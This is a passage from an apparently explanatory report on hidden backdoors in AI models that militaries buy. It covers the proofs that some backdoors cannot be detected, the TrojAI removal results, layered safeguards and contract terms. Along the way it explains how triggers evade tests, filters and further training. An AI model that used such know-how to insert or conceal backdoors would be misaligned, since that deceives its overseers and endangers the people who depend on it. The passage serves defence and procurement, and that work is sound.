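There are good reasons to doubt that this proof fully applies to the drone in case A. The drone's recogniser would have many layers. The inserter in the proof also controls training, whereas the labelling subcontractor controls only some labels, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Their trigger is a tiny, exact change to the model's numerical input, which paint seen through a moving camera could hardly reproduce. This last objection does not apply in case B, because text reaches the planning tool exactly as typed.

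Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, since someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well. They prove that, for a class of deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a network contains their own backdoor. This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost identical.

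However, the networks must meet three conditions, and many commercial models would not meet all of them. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend this kind of proof to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, although the clean model in their comparison is a version with noise added to its weights. They also found that further training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an existing theoretical result for language models as far from practical.

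These proofs limit what detectors can achieve, but detectors can still reduce the risk. Suppose one delivered model in 200 is sabotaged, and one sabotaged model in ten contains an undetectable behaviour. Even a detector that caught all the others would leave a chance of about one in 2,000 that an unflagged model was sabotaged, but that is a tenth of the original risk. A lone vandal is unlikely to use advanced cryptography, so the limit matters most when the suspected inserter is a state or the vendor itself.

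### Catching the trigger in use

A defender who waits until the model is in service has one advantage over an acceptance tester, because the attacker eventually has to show the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the mix of inputs that it will normally receive.
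2. Chance picks one input from that mix as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on nearly all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can check the suspect model's answer to the new input against its other answers. The defender predicts the answer from a small sample of them and compares the prediction with the model's actual answer, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Because the altered model is wrong so rarely, most samples contain only correct answers.

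The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the share of inputs on which the two models may disagree and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which models of that type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, the product is 0.001, so the defender would nearly always win. A rarer trigger therefore makes the defender's job easier in this game, even though it is harder to find in acceptance tests.

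The result is less encouraging when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender who can efficiently learn a type of model from examples can also efficiently defend that type. Some types are easier to defend than to learn. For small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general logic circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for them either.

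The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert. The labeller in case A chose the marking, so the favourable results do not apply to the drone.

### Removing a behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses hand washing to explain how a buyer might clean a model that it cannot successfully inspect. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and otherwise does no harm.

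They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and a user wants 27 + 35 but fears that the program gets that sum wrong. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks for 27 + 40 and 35 − 40. The program should answer 67 and 95, which the user then asks it to add, giving 62. The program is never given the original sum, only questions that look random. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the majority answer over several hundred repeats with different random numbers will almost certainly be correct.

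Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in some machine learning models. One version produces a whole clean model, while another uses fewer resources and produces a clean output for one input at a time. Either must take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could just train one. The methods need no access to the weights, so in principle they could suit case C.

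They work only when the correct answers closely follow a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such rule determines whether a photograph contains a tank, and nobody knows how to split the question into random photographs whose answers add up to the right one. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real systems.

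### What TrojAI's teams achieved

TrojAI tried more practical methods in its later rounds. NIST gave the teams a mixture of clean and tainted models without saying which were which. The teams treated them all, and NIST then tested the treated models on inputs with and without the triggers. It scored each method by its fidelity:

fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S is the attack success rate and A is accuracy on ordinary inputs, with 0 marking values before treatment and 1 marking values after it. If treatment cuts attack success from 90 to 9 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 93 per cent, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. For a clean model, only the accuracy term is used.

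Reese and colleagues sort the methods by where they act. Sample rejection refuses suspicious inputs while the model is in use. One such method runs the model on several slightly altered versions of each input and checks whether its answers vary as they do for known clean inputs. Input purification tries to destroy the trigger before the input reaches the model, for example by blurring a picture. Blurring works on fine patterns, but a cross large enough for a drone's camera to detect would probably survive any blur that left the tank recognisable.

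Adding random noise to the input has a similar limit. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this defence requires knowing roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a trigger that changes the input more.

Model correction changes the model itself. Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem to serve the hidden behaviour. A method called Selective Amnesia retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both the hidden behaviour and the ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

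A method from SRI International, a research institute, achieved the best published result on images. It compares the model's activations on a new picture with its activations on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures, while the other corrects the activations so that the model can still produce an output.

| Method, image round of June 2024 | Attack success after treatment | Accuracy of tainted models on clean pictures | Accuracy of clean models |
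|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last column matters a great deal to a buyer that treats every delivery. If one model in 200 is tainted, the buyer treats 199 clean models for every tainted one, and this kind of pruning would ruin many of the clean ones. Activation correction did little damage. If it worked as well in case A, a marked tank would probably soon be detected.

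That is a big assumption, because SRI trained its method on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of which contained patch triggers. The method also depends on suitable reference pictures. In a related test, using pictures from a different subject raised attack success from 18 to 29 per cent and lowered tainted models' accuracy on clean pictures from 97 to 90 per cent.

Results for language models were much worse. The entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66 per cent. Another entry cut the rate to 41 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing, on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with four options per question. A ministry could not use such a model as the planning tool in case B, even if the hidden behaviour had gone.

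Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of hidden behaviours an unsolved scientific problem, because nobody can reliably remove one without harming normal performance, and no current method guarantees that nothing remains. A buyer also cannot measure whether removal worked because, unlike NIST, it has no trigger to test.

Further training also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any network there is another, only one layer deeper, that gives identical answers and does not change under ordinary further training. A careful buyer would at least notice that the weights had not changed.

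### Safeguards around the model

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including data and provenance checks, input filters, and continuous monitoring. Some safeguards work even if nobody identifies the trigger.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Where it helps | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from trusted data | New labels, computing and tests | A, and B in part | A trigger learned from anything the buyer reused |
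| A second model from another source | A second purchase and more disagreements to settle | A and C, and B if the base models differ | A trigger that both models learned |
| Limits on commands | Slower work | B and C more than A | A trigger whose harm stays within the limits |
| Monitoring | Storage and analysts' time | A and B, and C if the buyer keeps the logs | A trigger used once, at a decisive moment |
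| Reverting to an earlier version | Keeping that version ready | C, if the buyer holds a fixed copy | A trigger that the earlier version also contains |

In case A, a second firm could relabel the 100,000 pictures. At two minutes a picture, this would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person, which is affordable for a drone programme. The buyer would then train a new recogniser from a base model it trusts, instead of continuing from the delivered weights. It would also have to test the result as a new component, because several training runs on the same data can produce different models, as the Department of Defense manual on operational testing points out.

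The buyer in case B can repeat the fine-tuning, but it cannot repeat the base model's training without the data and a great deal of computing power. It could switch to a smaller model that it or an ally has trained. The buyer in case C has nothing to retrain.

Running two models side by side is more useful in service than in an acceptance test, because in service the enemy supplies the trigger, which testers do not know. Suppose the sabotaged recogniser misses 90 per cent of marked tanks, and an independent one misses 5 per cent of all tanks. If the drone reports a vehicle whenever either recogniser finds one, it misses only 4.5 per cent of marked tanks. This can double the false alarms, and running both on board adds weight and uses more battery. When the models produce plans or reports, an officer has to settle their disagreements and may not notice a slightly slower plan among them.

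Limits on the commands a model can issue restrict the effects of a wrong answer. The planning tool could draft orders without being able to send them, and ordinary software could reject any plan that exceeded a bridge's weight limit or left a convoy without fuel. A frontier model that acts as an agent could work on copies of files without being able to delete the originals. These limits apply whatever triggers the hidden behaviour, but they do little against omissions. A recogniser that controls nothing can still miss a tank, so the patrol's rules should not let it treat an empty screen as proof that the road is clear.

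The Department of Defense manual requires operational testing to continue once a system is in service. It also requires testers to evaluate the consequences of possible errors and vulnerabilities, which gives them reason to ask what would happen if the recogniser failed at the worst moment. For case A, monitoring means keeping the raw video and checking it against what patrols later find. If the recogniser normally misses one tank in 20, three misses in a row would happen by chance about one time in 8,000. An analyst who then compared the roofs could find the marking after three losses instead of thirty. For case B, analysts could compare planned arrival times with actual ones, although weather and enemy action would obscure a small delay.

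Reverting works only if the earlier version is clean and ready to run. In case C, a ministry that keeps last quarter's model on its own network could switch back within minutes if the other software still works with it. In case B, an earlier planning tool would probably share the suspect base model, so a tool built on a different base model would be a better reserve. If the trigger is a date, every version that contains the behaviour fails on the same day. The most dependable reserve is then a way of working without the model, such as having an operator watch the video, which units would have to practise.

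### What to put in the contract

A buyer should first settle its right to inspect the model, because standard contract wording on data and software may not cover training data or weights. The contract should require the supplier to deliver the final weights, the base model, the labelled data, the training code and settings, and the random seeds. It should also state what the buyer may do with them. Many commercial software licences forbid reverse engineering, and a supplier could argue that trigger inversion is a form of it. The US government has traditionally bought commercial software under the same licence the seller offers the public, so a programme office may need to negotiate an exception. It also needs permission to show the material to outside specialists and to retrain the model.

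A frontier developer in case C will probably refuse to hand over its weights. It might agree to let cleared assessors examine them on its own premises, or to provide the output probabilities that some detectors need.

A warranty against inserted functions would state that nobody has put behaviour into the model that is not in its specification. If the prime contractor promises only that it knows of no such behaviour, the promise is true in case A but worthless to the buyer. An unconditional promise that covers subcontractors and base models makes the prime contractor liable for anything that subcontractors or base model developers inserted. This gives it a reason to check their work, though it will charge for the risk or may decline to bid.

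Even an unconditional warranty requires proof that a hidden behaviour was inserted, so the contract should also set a performance limit, for example that paint and markings will not lower the recogniser's detection rate by more than two percentage points. The warranty period should start when the behaviour is discovered, since a behaviour can stay dormant for years.

Liability after acceptance is the hardest term to negotiate. The exception for latent defects may give the buyer a repair or some of its money back, but the price of a recogniser is small compared with the loss of vehicles and lives that a defect could cause. Two long-standing American clauses limit claims for such losses. Under 52.246-23, a contractor is generally not liable for damage to other government property that a defect causes after acceptance, unless its managers acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct. Under 52.212-4,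 the seller of a commercial product does not pay for consequential losses from accepted items unless an express warranty provides for it. The regulations are being revised, so a programme office should check which wording its contract contains.

These clauses do not mention behaviours planted in a model's weights, and the exception for managers would not cover sabotage by a labeller. Individual contracts can add stronger terms, but most military contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many do. Counterfeit electronics offer a precedent for a general rule. In the 2012 defence authorisation act, Congress made contractors responsible for detecting counterfeit parts and, with some exceptions, for the cost of replacing them. A similar rule for models would be harder to apply, because a laboratory can usually identify a fake chip, while a hidden behaviour may leave no evidence that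 would satisfy a court.

Financial penalties also deter only those who expect to pay them. A small labelling firm could go bankrupt long before it covered the loss of a tank, and a foreign intelligence service would not care about the penalty. A programme office with little bargaining power should probably ask first for preserved records. An independent custodian could keep each version's weights, the labels and the labellers' names under seal, and open them only after a serious failure. Storage is cheap, and investigators could not recreate those records once the supplier had deleted them.
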